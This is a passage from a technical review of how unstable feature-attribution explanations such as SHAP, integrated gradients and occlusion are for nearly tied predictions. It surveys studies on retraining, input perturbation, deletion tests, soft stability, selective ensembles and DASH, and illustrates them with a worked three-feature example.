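Much of this instability is sampling error. On Give Me Some Credit, two runs on a transformer model produced different sets of top three features in 49% of comparisons with 100 background rows, but in 19% with 1,600. On a small diabetes dataset, using all the training data as background almost eliminated the disagreement. These figures cover all predictions, but extra rows should also reduce sampling error for near ties.

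### Different training data

Retraining can change an attribution even when the input and the explanation software stay the same. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* estimates this effect without retraining. In a decision tree, each input reaches a leaf, whose probability is the share of its training examples that belong to the target class. The method adds a few hypothetical training examples of unknown class. A leaf with 20 positive examples out of 60 has a probability of 0.333, and one more example would change this to 20/61 (0.328) or 21/61 (0.344). The method then finds the placements of the hypothetical examples that lower and raise each SHAP score the most, and reports the range between these two extremes as an interval.

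The paper tested this on random forests of 100 trees, with two imaginary examples. It defined the margin as the difference between the two classes' probabilities and correlated it with the average width of the intervals:

| Dataset | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|
| Diabetes | −0.74 |
| Mortality | −0.72 |
| Ionosphere | −0.65 |
| Breast cancer | −0.46 |

Smaller margins were associated with wider intervals on all four datasets. The comparison excludes single trees because they give every input in a leaf the same probability, so their margins take only a few values. Averaging 100 trees produces a smoother range of margins.

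The paper describes this result as expected because ambiguous predictions are more fragile, but the method doesn't guarantee it. If a leaf has N real examples and m imaginary ones, its probability range has width m/(N + m), so a leaf at 0.5 is no more uncertain than an equally large leaf at 0.95. The result may arise because trees keep splitting regions where the classes are mixed, which leaves ambiguous inputs in smaller leaves, where the range is wider.

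The authors also compared the intervals with the effects of actual retraining. They trained 100 forests on random resamples of the data and recorded how much each feature's score changed. The correlation between this change and interval width was between 0.80 and 0.92. They calculated the correlation across the features of each input and then averaged over inputs, so it supports using the intervals to identify which features of an input have unstable scores. It does not show whether the intervals can identify which inputs have less stable attributions.

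Two features' intervals can overlap even if the features can't swap ranks. For one patient whom a single tree classified as non-diabetic, the score for glucose ranged in size from 0.133 to 0.141, and the score for body mass index from 0.122 to 0.135. The lowest value for glucose and the highest for body mass index may require different placements of the imaginary examples, so the paper recommends calculating an interval for the difference between the two scores. Both features stayed clearly ahead of the rest, so they were reliably the top two, whichever ranked first.

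Shaikhina, Bhatt and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of Uncertainty on the Quality of Feature Importance Explanations*, did retrain their models. They changed the starting point of the training and the subset of data, then measured the variance of each feature's score across the resulting models. On a census dataset for predicting income, the average variances, multiplied by 1,000, were:

| Method | Uncertain inputs | Other inputs |
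|---|---|---|
| Exact Shapley values | 0.39 | 0.07 |
| TreeSHAP | 0.44 | 0.08 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.81 | 0.19 |
| Integrated gradients | 46.48 | 20.00 |
| SmoothGrad | 19.97 | 20.35 |

The SHAP methods explained boosted trees and the gradient methods explained neural networks, so the two groups of rows aren't comparable. SmoothGrad, which here averages integrated gradients over noisy copies of the input, had less than half the variance of integrated gradients on uncertain inputs and about the same variance on the others.

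Shaikhina and colleagues counted an input as uncertain if the models disagreed unusually strongly on it, or if the average probability was unusually close to 0.5. They call these inputs "out-of-distribution", although they didn't select them for being unlike the training data. Only the second kind, the low-confidence inputs, resembles near ties.

Some of the extra variance is unavoidable for inputs on which the models disagree. Suppose two models use the running example's three features and have a margin of zero at the baseline, but one has a margin of 0.1 at the input and the other 1.1. By completeness, their attributions must sum to 0.1 and 1.1, so the scores for at least one feature must differ by at least 1/3. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the extra variance comes from closeness to the boundary.

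### Small changes to the input

Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition*, perturbed the inputs and used the local Lipschitz estimate to measure how much SHAP attributions changed on ten tabular datasets. They correlated this estimate with aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from classes overlapping in the data, as distinct from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from having too little data.

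A near tie can involve aleatoric or epistemic uncertainty. If every tree in a forest gives class A a probability of 0.5, the forest's prediction is 0.5 and the uncertainty is entirely aleatoric. If half the trees give A a probability of 1 and the other half give it 0, the prediction is still 0.5 but the uncertainty is entirely epistemic, so a small margin isn't enough to tell which kind is present.

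Zhu and colleagues estimated aleatoric uncertainty in three ways. They also correlated it with the distance to the nearest training example of another class, which serves as a rough check on whether it tracks closeness to the boundary. Averaging their published correlations over the ten datasets gives:

| Source of the uncertainty estimate | Correlation with distance to another class | Correlation with SHAP instability | The same, without the 30% of inputs with the most epistemic uncertainty |
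|---|---|---|---|
| Labels of the nearest training examples | −0.69 | 0.21 | 0.43 |
| Distances to the centre of each class | −0.40 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| Predictions of the forest's trees | −0.18 | 0.32 | 0.27 |

SHAP was usually less stable where the classes were mixed, but the relationship was modest and varied between datasets. The estimate from neighbouring labels correlated most strongly with the distance to another class, as expected, since both depend on nearby training examples. It also gave the only negative correlations with instability, on three of the ten datasets. On a wine dataset, removing the inputs with the most epistemic uncertainty changed the correlation from −0.31 to 0.52. This suggests that sparse data can hide the effect of mixed classes, although removing such inputs lowered the average correlation for the forest's estimate.

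The measure doesn't require the altered input to keep its predicted label. If the software computed attributions for whichever class was predicted, some of the instability could come from a change in the class being explained rather than from the model.

They propose to withhold explanations when epistemic uncertainty is high. Otherwise, they would show feature scores when aleatoric uncertainty is low, and the nearest example with a different label when it is high. The evidence on distances supports part of this advice, since the nearest example with a different label is typically closer when the input is ambiguous. The evidence on stability is weaker, because with a correlation of 0.2 or 0.3, many ambiguous inputs still have stable SHAP scores and many clear ones have unstable scores.

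### When the label stays the same

Attributions can be unstable even when the predicted label stays the same. Agarwal and colleagues cite earlier evidence that tiny changes to an input can substantially alter its explanation, including 2019 papers by Ghorbani, Abid and Zou and by Dombrowski and colleagues. In their own experiment, Agarwal and colleagues made 50 slightly altered copies of each of 100 inputs from three tabular datasets and kept the predicted label fixed. No method they tested was completely stable. SmoothGrad was the most stable when they measured the change in attributions relative to the change in the model's hidden representation or logits.

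Language classifiers provide a more striking example. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems*, used occlusion to find the most important word in a text. They then edited the text, for instance by introducing typos, deleting or shuffling words, using synonyms, or translating it into German and back. The flip rate is the share of edits after which the most important word was different. They tested six models on three datasets, 64,800 cases in all:

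| Model | Flip rate, all edits | Flip rate, label unchanged | Cases with the label unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.475 | 0.471 | 99.2% |
| RoBERTa | 0.465 | 0.465 | 100% |
| Qwen 7B | 0.147 | 0.125 | 96.1% |
| Llama 8B | 0.150 | 0.133 | 96.3% |
| Qwen 14B | 0.119 | 0.105 | 96.8% |
| Llama 70B | 0.083 | 0.075 | 98.5% |

BERT's most important word changed in nearly half of all cases, although its predicted label almost never did. Zhang and colleagues don't report margins, but a prediction that stays the same through so many edits is unlikely to be nearly tied. Most of BERT's instability must therefore have a cause other than near ties.

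A change of label still matters. For the four larger models, the figures in the table imply that the top word changed in very roughly 55% to 70% of the cases where the label changed, compared with 8% to 13% of those where it didn't. One would expect this if the software switched to explaining the new label, though an edit that changes the label may also do more damage to the text. Label changes were so rare that they account for less than a fifth of the changes in these models' top words.

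The flip rate depended heavily on the kind of edit. Deleting words gave an average flip rate of 0.834 for BERT and RoBERTa, compared with about 0.03 for synonyms and translation. *Investigating the Impact of Model Instability on Explanations and Uncertainty* (2024) likewise found that replacing words with synonyms changed attributions less than replacing them with other tokens.

Some of the flips counted after deletion may not be changes in which word is most important. The published formula compares the positions of the most important words, not the words themselves. If the software follows the formula literally, deleting an earlier word shifts the most important word to a new position, which counts as a flip. This can't be the whole explanation, because translation can also move words and rarely caused flips.

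The larger models may also look more stable than they are. When several words tie for the highest score, the software selects the one that comes first in the text. If a model is so confident that removing any one word leaves its reported probability unchanged, every word scores zero and the first word is selected both before and after the edit. Zhang and colleagues meant their comparison of unchanged labels to rule out effects of extreme confidence, but it doesn't rule out this one. They also acknowledge that their larger models differ from BERT in both size and architecture, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two.

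### Why the results can't be pooled

These studies all measure instability, but they change different things and use different definitions of an uncertain prediction:

| Study | What changes | How it identifies uncertain predictions | How it measures change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hwang and colleagues | Background data | Probability between 0.4 and 0.6 | Distances, top features and rankings |
| *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* | Two imaginary training examples | Small difference in probability | Width of each score's interval |
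| Shaikhina and colleagues | Training data and starting point | Disagreement between models or low confidence | Variance of the scores |
| Zhu and colleagues | The input | Mixed classes nearby | Largest change per unit of distance |
| Agarwal and colleagues | The input, with the label fixed | Not measured | Largest relative change |
| Zhang and colleagues | The text | Not measured | Whether the top word changes |

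The correlation of −0.74 with interval width and the fivefold difference in variance are on different scales, and converting them to a common one wouldn't help much because they concern different problems. Using more background rows can reduce the variation that Hwang and colleagues measured, but it can't make retrained models agree.

None of these definitions of uncertainty exactly matches a near tie either. A probability between 0.4 and 0.6 means a two-class margin below about 0.41, but the prediction is a near tie only if the contributions are much larger than that margin. A model that has learned almost nothing may give every input a probability near 0.5 without having any large contributions that cancel out.

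The result can also depend on how change is measured. On Give Me Some Credit, 49% of the transformer's pairs of runs had different top-three sets, but almost no pairs exceeded the reference level for distance. Distances, unlike rankings, are also biased when the target is a probability, because a small change in the margin moves the probability about five times as much at 0.5 as at 0.95. The same fluctuation in the model can therefore look larger near a tie.

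The attribution method affects stability even when everything else is fixed. Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, compared heatmaps from three chest X-ray classifiers before and after fine-tuning, using only the 2,430 images that all three classified correctly both times. With LayerCAM, a relative of Grad-CAM, the highlighted regions overlapped most in InceptionV3 (0.777, against 0.699 for DenseNet201). With Grad-CAM++, another relative, they overlapped most in DenseNet201 (0.690, against 0.643 for InceptionV3). ResNet50V2 came last with both methods, so Elangovan and Ting overstate the change when they call it a complete reversal. Still, a ranking of models by stability under one method may not hold under another.

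The four studies that measured uncertainty mostly found that attributions vary more when predictions are uncertain. Their agreement is some evidence for this pattern because they disturbed different parts of the process, but two of them come from the same research group, and the way Shaikhina and colleagues selected inputs partly predetermined their result. Near ties therefore warrant more careful checks, though confident predictions may still have unstable explanations. Attributions that are stable under one kind of change may also be unstable under another. For example, a bank whose SHAP rankings don't change with the background data still can't tell whether retraining the model or slightly changing an applicant's income would produce different reasons.

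## How can an attribution of a near tie be checked?

Some parts of an explanation can be reliable when others are not. In the running example, moving the baseline by 0.1 reverses the ranking of x1 and x2, but x1 still favours A and x2 still favours B. A check should therefore test each claim separately.

### A procedure for one prediction

The following steps work with any attribution method that accepts a margin as its target:

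1. Report the margin.
2. Fix the pair of classes and the direction of the comparison. The target remains A's logit minus B's, even at altered inputs where B wins.
3. Attribute both logits and their difference.
4. Calculate the cancellation ratio of the difference.
5. Repeat the attribution with other plausible baselines, with new random seeds if the method uses sampling, and with small changes to the input.
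6. State which signs and ranks stayed the same throughout.

It's best to choose the baselines and the size of the input changes before seeing any results. Someone who has already seen the results could choose a range of tests narrow enough for almost any claim to pass, or wide enough for almost any claim to fail.

For the running example, the margin is 0.1. With a zero baseline, the attributions are (3, 1, 2) for logit A, (1, 2.9, 2) for logit B and (2, −1.9, 0) for the difference. The cancellation ratio is 39, a warning that a small change in one score could reverse the total. Repeating the attribution of the difference gives:

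| Setting | x1 | x2 | x3 | Total | Largest score by size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original input, baseline (0, 0, 0) | 2 | −1.9 | 0 | 0.1 | x1 |
| Baseline (0.1, 0, 0) | 1.8 | −1.9 | 0 | −0.1 | x2 |
| Baseline (0, 0.1, 0) | 2 | −1.71 | 0 | 0.29 | x1 |
| x1 lowered to 0.94, zero baseline | 1.88 | −1.9 | 0 | −0.02 | x2 |

Integrated gradients has no random seed to vary here. SHAP has one if it draws its background rows at random. With 100 rows, two runs give different top features 46% of the time, as calculated in the previous section. The signs of the scores almost never change, because each average score is about ten standard deviations from zero.

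The signs of all three attributions stay the same in these tests, counting x3's zero as a sign, but the order of x1 and x2 changes. A fair summary is that A led B by 0.1, x1 counted towards A and x2 towards B by nearly equal amounts, and x3 made no difference. The evidence doesn't support calling x1 "the main reason".

Of the claims that passed the checks, the one about x3 is more general than the one about x2. x3's score is zero for every baseline and input, but x2's score becomes positive when the baseline is the nearest tied point. The summary should therefore state which baselines it covers.

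The number of repeats also matters. Five runs of SHAP, the number Hwang and colleagues used, will reveal large sampling errors. But if a rank reverses in 10% of runs, there is a 59% chance that the reversal won't appear in any of the five.

### Removing features in order

Repeating an attribution tests whether it is stable, but not whether it is faithful to the model. Deletion and insertion tests check faithfulness by removing or restoring features in order of their attribution scores and measuring how the model's output changes.

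*AttributionLab* (2023) describes the usual scoring for images, which is to record the probability of the labelled class after each step and calculate the area under the resulting curve. A smaller area is better for deletion and a larger one for insertion. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) points out that inserting the most important pixels is the same as deleting all the others, so an insertion test that starts with the most important pixels is equivalent to a deletion test that starts with the least important.

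Both tests use only the order of the scores. In the running example, the attributions of logit A and of the margin both rank x1 first, x3 second and x2 last. Deleting x1 lowers A's probability from 0.525 to 0.130, then deleting x3 leaves it unchanged, and deleting x2 raises it to 0.500. The two attributions get the same result, although one gives x3 a third of the credit and the other gives it none.

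The result also depends on how the program sorts the scores. If it sorts the margin's scores by absolute size, it deletes x2 second. A's probability then rises back to 0.500 one step earlier, and its average over the three steps increases from 0.253 to 0.377. The same correct attribution now looks worse because x2 ranks high for lowering A's probability.

### Why counting label flips fails

Some tests count changes in the predicted class instead of measuring the fall in probability. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) does this for language models, removing 5% of the tokens at each of 20 steps. Value Zeroing, one of the methods it compares, scores tokens by zeroing them and measuring the effect on the prediction, so in theory it should have the advantage in a test that measures the same effect. Counting class changes may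 reduce this advantage, which is a reasonable argument for counting them.

At a near tie, however, removing even a slight supporter can flip the label, as with occlusion. Suppose three features add 4, 0.2 and −4.1 to A's lead, so that A wins by 0.1:

| Feature removed | A's lead afterwards | Change in the lead | Does the label flip? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong supporter | −3.9 | −4.0 | Yes |
| Slight supporter | −0.1 | −0.2 | Yes |
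| Strong opponent | 4.2 | 4.1 | No |

The change in the lead distinguishes all three features. The flip count gives the two supporters equal importance, although one has 20 times the effect of the other, and it misses the opponent, which has the largest effect.

Deleting several features in sequence doesn't solve the problem. Whichever supporter is deleted first, B wins after both the first and second deletions, so an attribution that wrongly ranks the slight supporter first has the same flip curve as a correct one. The average lead over the two deletions does differ, at −2.1 for the wrong order and −4.0 for the correct one.

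Label flips are more informative when the winning class has a larger lead. If the opposing feature subtracted only 0.5, A would lead by 3.7. Removing the strong supporting feature would then flip the label, but removing the slight one would not.

Measuring probabilities avoids this problem but makes it hard to compare near ties with confident predictions. *How explainable are adversarially-robust CNNs?* (2022) tested nine attribution methods on ten image networks and 2,000 ImageNet photographs. The deletion score for an image had a rank correlation of 0.78 with the network's confidence in its prediction. Across networks, the correlation between average score and average confidence was 0.88. Lower deletion scores are better, so a near tie tends to score well simply because its probability starts lower. A safer test compares different attributions of the same prediction and includes a random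 ordering as a control.

Removing features can also create unusual inputs. Wang and colleagues note in their review of gradient-based methods that the score may fall because of this shift in the data rather than the loss of useful information. This matters more when the margin is small. If blacking out any patch of an image lowered A's lead by 0.3, every deletion would change the prediction when A led by only 0.1. Removing random patches of the same size would show how large this effect is.

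### Soft stability

Another test is whether the predicted class stays the same when other features are added to those an attribution selects. Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, give an example in which LIME selects patches of a photograph of a loggerhead turtle. The model recognises the turtle from these patches alone, but adding three more patches changes its prediction to a coral reef.

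Their measure, soft stability, works as follows:

1. Keep the features with the highest scores (the top 25% in their experiments), mask the rest and record the predicted class.
2. Add back up to r masked features, choosing at random among all the possible additions, including none.
3. Check whether the predicted class is the same as in step 1.
4. Repeat many times. The share of samples with the same class estimates the stability rate.

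An older measure, hard stability, requires the class to stay the same for every possible addition of up to r features. Checking them all is usually infeasible, whereas estimating the stability rate needs few samples. For the estimate to be within ε of the true rate with a probability of at least 1 − δ, the number of samples must satisfy

N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

With ε and δ both equal to 0.1, N is 150, however many features the input has. The guarantee covers random additions, so a rare combination could still change the prediction. It also does not cover whether another run of LIME would select the same features.

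Jin and colleagues tested three image networks on 2,000 ImageNet photographs, each divided into 196 patches, and the language model RoBERTa on 10,653 short texts. On images, LIME and SHAP had the highest stability rates, ahead of the gradient-based methods, and every method did better than a random selection of patches. On text, the methods had similar stability rates. Averaging a classifier's predictions over randomly masked copies of the input often raised the stability rate, with little loss of accuracy if each feature had at least a 50% chance of staying unmasked.

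They did not test near ties separately, but the definition allows some inferences. The rate compares one masked input with other masked inputs, so a near tie at the full input need not lower it. In the running example, suppose the attribution selects only x1:

| Features present | A's lead if x1 is 1 | A's lead if x1 is 0.94 |
|---|---|---|
| x1 | 2 | 1.88 |
| x1 and x2 | 0.1 | −0.02 |
| x1 and x3 | 2 | 1.88 |
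| All three | 0.1 | −0.02 |

When x1 is 1, A wins in all four rows, so the explanation has a perfect stability rate of 1 for additions of up to two features, even though the prediction is nearly tied. When x1 is 0.94, B wins in two of the rows and the rate drops to 0.5, although the leads have changed by only 0.12. The rate has the same weakness as a flip test because it counts label changes.

The rate can also be low because the selected features alone leave the classes nearly tied. If they give A a lead of 0.1, and the added features typically move the lead by about 2 in either direction, nearly half of the additions will flip the label. Jin and colleagues prove a lower bound on the stability rate of the form 1 − Q/γ, where Q depends on how strongly the added features affect the output and γ is the distance from the masked input's output to the decision threshold. As γ approaches zero,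 the bound falls below zero and so guarantees nothing, although the true rate may still be high.

For a near tie, recording A's lead in every sample as well as the label would help. In the table, the leads of 0.1 would show that the perfect stability rate was fragile. Jin and colleagues also caution that the rate depends on how many features one selects and how one masks the others.

### Retraining and abstaining

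The tests so far take the trained model as given, but retraining may change the winner of a near tie. The selective ensembles that Black and colleagues propose turn this into a test of whether to make a prediction at all:

1. Train several models with different random seeds, or with one training example left out each time.
2. Count how many models vote for each class.
3. Test whether the split between the top two classes could plausibly have come from tossing a fair coin.
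4. If the test rejects this at the 5% level, return the winning class. Otherwise, abstain.

Five models are too few to meet a 5% threshold, because even a unanimous vote would occur 6.25% of the time if each model voted by flipping a fair coin. Ten models must split at least 9 to 1, and twenty at least 15 to 5. Black and colleagues prove that, for any input, the vote has at most a 5% chance of returning a class other than the one this training procedure predicts most often, though that most frequent class may still be wrong.

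They compared 24 single models on the five tabular datasets and a smaller number on two image datasets. When the seeds differed, at least two single models disagreed on 57% of the test inputs for German Credit and on 4% to 10% for the other datasets. Selective ensembles never gave conflicting predictions, presumably not counting cases where one ensemble predicted and another abstained. With ten models per ensemble, the ensembles abstained on 29% of inputs for German Credit and 3% to 6% for the other datasets. With twenty, the rates fell to 17% and 1% to 4%.

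In one study, an ensemble's prediction was explained by averaging its models' gradients for the majority class. This roughly doubled the agreement between attributions on the study's main measures, and agreement kept rising with more models. Letting the ensemble abstain increased agreement further where abstentions were common, especially on the German Credit dataset. Part of that further increase comes from leaving out the least consistent inputs, so it doesn't mean that near ties became easier to explain.

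Abstention also differs from detecting a near tie, because the vote doesn't depend on the size of each model's margin. Suppose retraining the running example gives margins that average 0.1. If their standard deviation is 0.05, about 98% of the models choose A, and an ensemble of twenty will almost always predict A. If the standard deviation is 0.5, only 58% choose A, and the ensemble abstains about 91% of the time. The average margin is the same in both cases, so the margins are worth reporting along with the vote.

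### Averaging over correlated features

Even if retrained models agree on the winner, they may divide the credit differently between correlated features. *The Attribution Impossibility* addresses this with DASH, a method that averages SHAP values over many retrained models. In each model, it takes the mean absolute SHAP value of each feature over a test set. It then averages these values and tests the difference between each pair of features:

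Z = |average difference| / (s/√M)

Here M is the number of models and s is the standard deviation of the difference between models. Under this method, if Z is below 1.96, the order of the two features is unreliable and they should be reported as tied.

Experiments on artificial data with correlated features, mostly using the tree-based method XGBoost, measured how often the order of two correlated features reversed:

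| Method | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.7 | Correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 16.0% | 16.4% | 18.7% |
| One model, SHAP on resampled data | 16.2% | 16.1% | 18.8% |
| DASH with 25 models | 3.8% | 3.1% | 3.7% |

Resampling the data for SHAP made no difference because it doesn't address disagreement between models. Averaging over 25 models reduced reversals by a factor of four to five. However, the least stable pair in a breast cancer dataset still reversed 29.8% of the time with 25 models, so the paper's summary overstates the benefit when it gives a rate below 1% for 25 or more models.

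The method's formula requires at least 2.71σ²/Δ² models to reduce reversals to 5%, where Δ is the average gap between the two features' scores and σ is the standard deviation of that gap. A near tie can therefore require many models. In the running example, suppose the sizes of x1's and x2's scores vary independently across retrained models, with standard deviations of 0.2 and 0.19. The gap between their average sizes is 0.1, so reducing reversals to 5% takes 21 models. Halving the gap would quadruple that number. The signs need no averaging because both scores are about ten standard deviations from zero.

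These results don't directly test explanations of individual predictions. Mean absolute values discard the signs, so DASH can't show whether a feature favoured A or B at a particular input. The paper argues that individual explanations are at least as unstable on average, but two features with similar importance across a dataset may have very different scores at one input. Many of the experiments changed the test data along with the seed. With a fixed test set, the number of unstable pairs in the breast cancer data fell from 162 to 102, out of 435.

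A pair of features can also pass the Z-test when individual models often disagree about their order. With 25 models and a Z of 1.96, the paper's formula implies that about 35% of models rank the two features in the opposite order. Passing the test shows that the average order is fairly certain, but the deployed model may still rank the features the other way.

Averaging scores across retrained models can also produce an attribution that matches none of them. Suppose half of the models give x1 and x2 scores of (2, −1.9) for A's lead, and the other half give (−1.9, 2). Every model is nearly tied, with a cancellation ratio of 39. The average is (0.05, 0.05), with a ratio of 1, as if both features slightly favoured A. Averaging absolute values gives (1.95, 1.95), which preserves the sizes of the scores but hides the models' disagreement about their signs. Calculating the cancellation ratio for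 each model before averaging would reveal the cancellation, and reporting how often each feature's score is positive or negative would reveal the disagreement.

The average also doesn't explain a loan refusal if the bank used only one of these models to make it. DASH leaves the deployed model unchanged, and that model may have relied entirely on one of two correlated features that the average reports as tied. For debugging, *The Attribution Impossibility* recommends showing the deployed model's own SHAP values beside the average, with a warning that they are unstable. Showing both would also be sensible for a refused applicant. A selective ensemble avoids this problem because the ensemble itself makes the decision, so the averaged gradients come from the models that voted.
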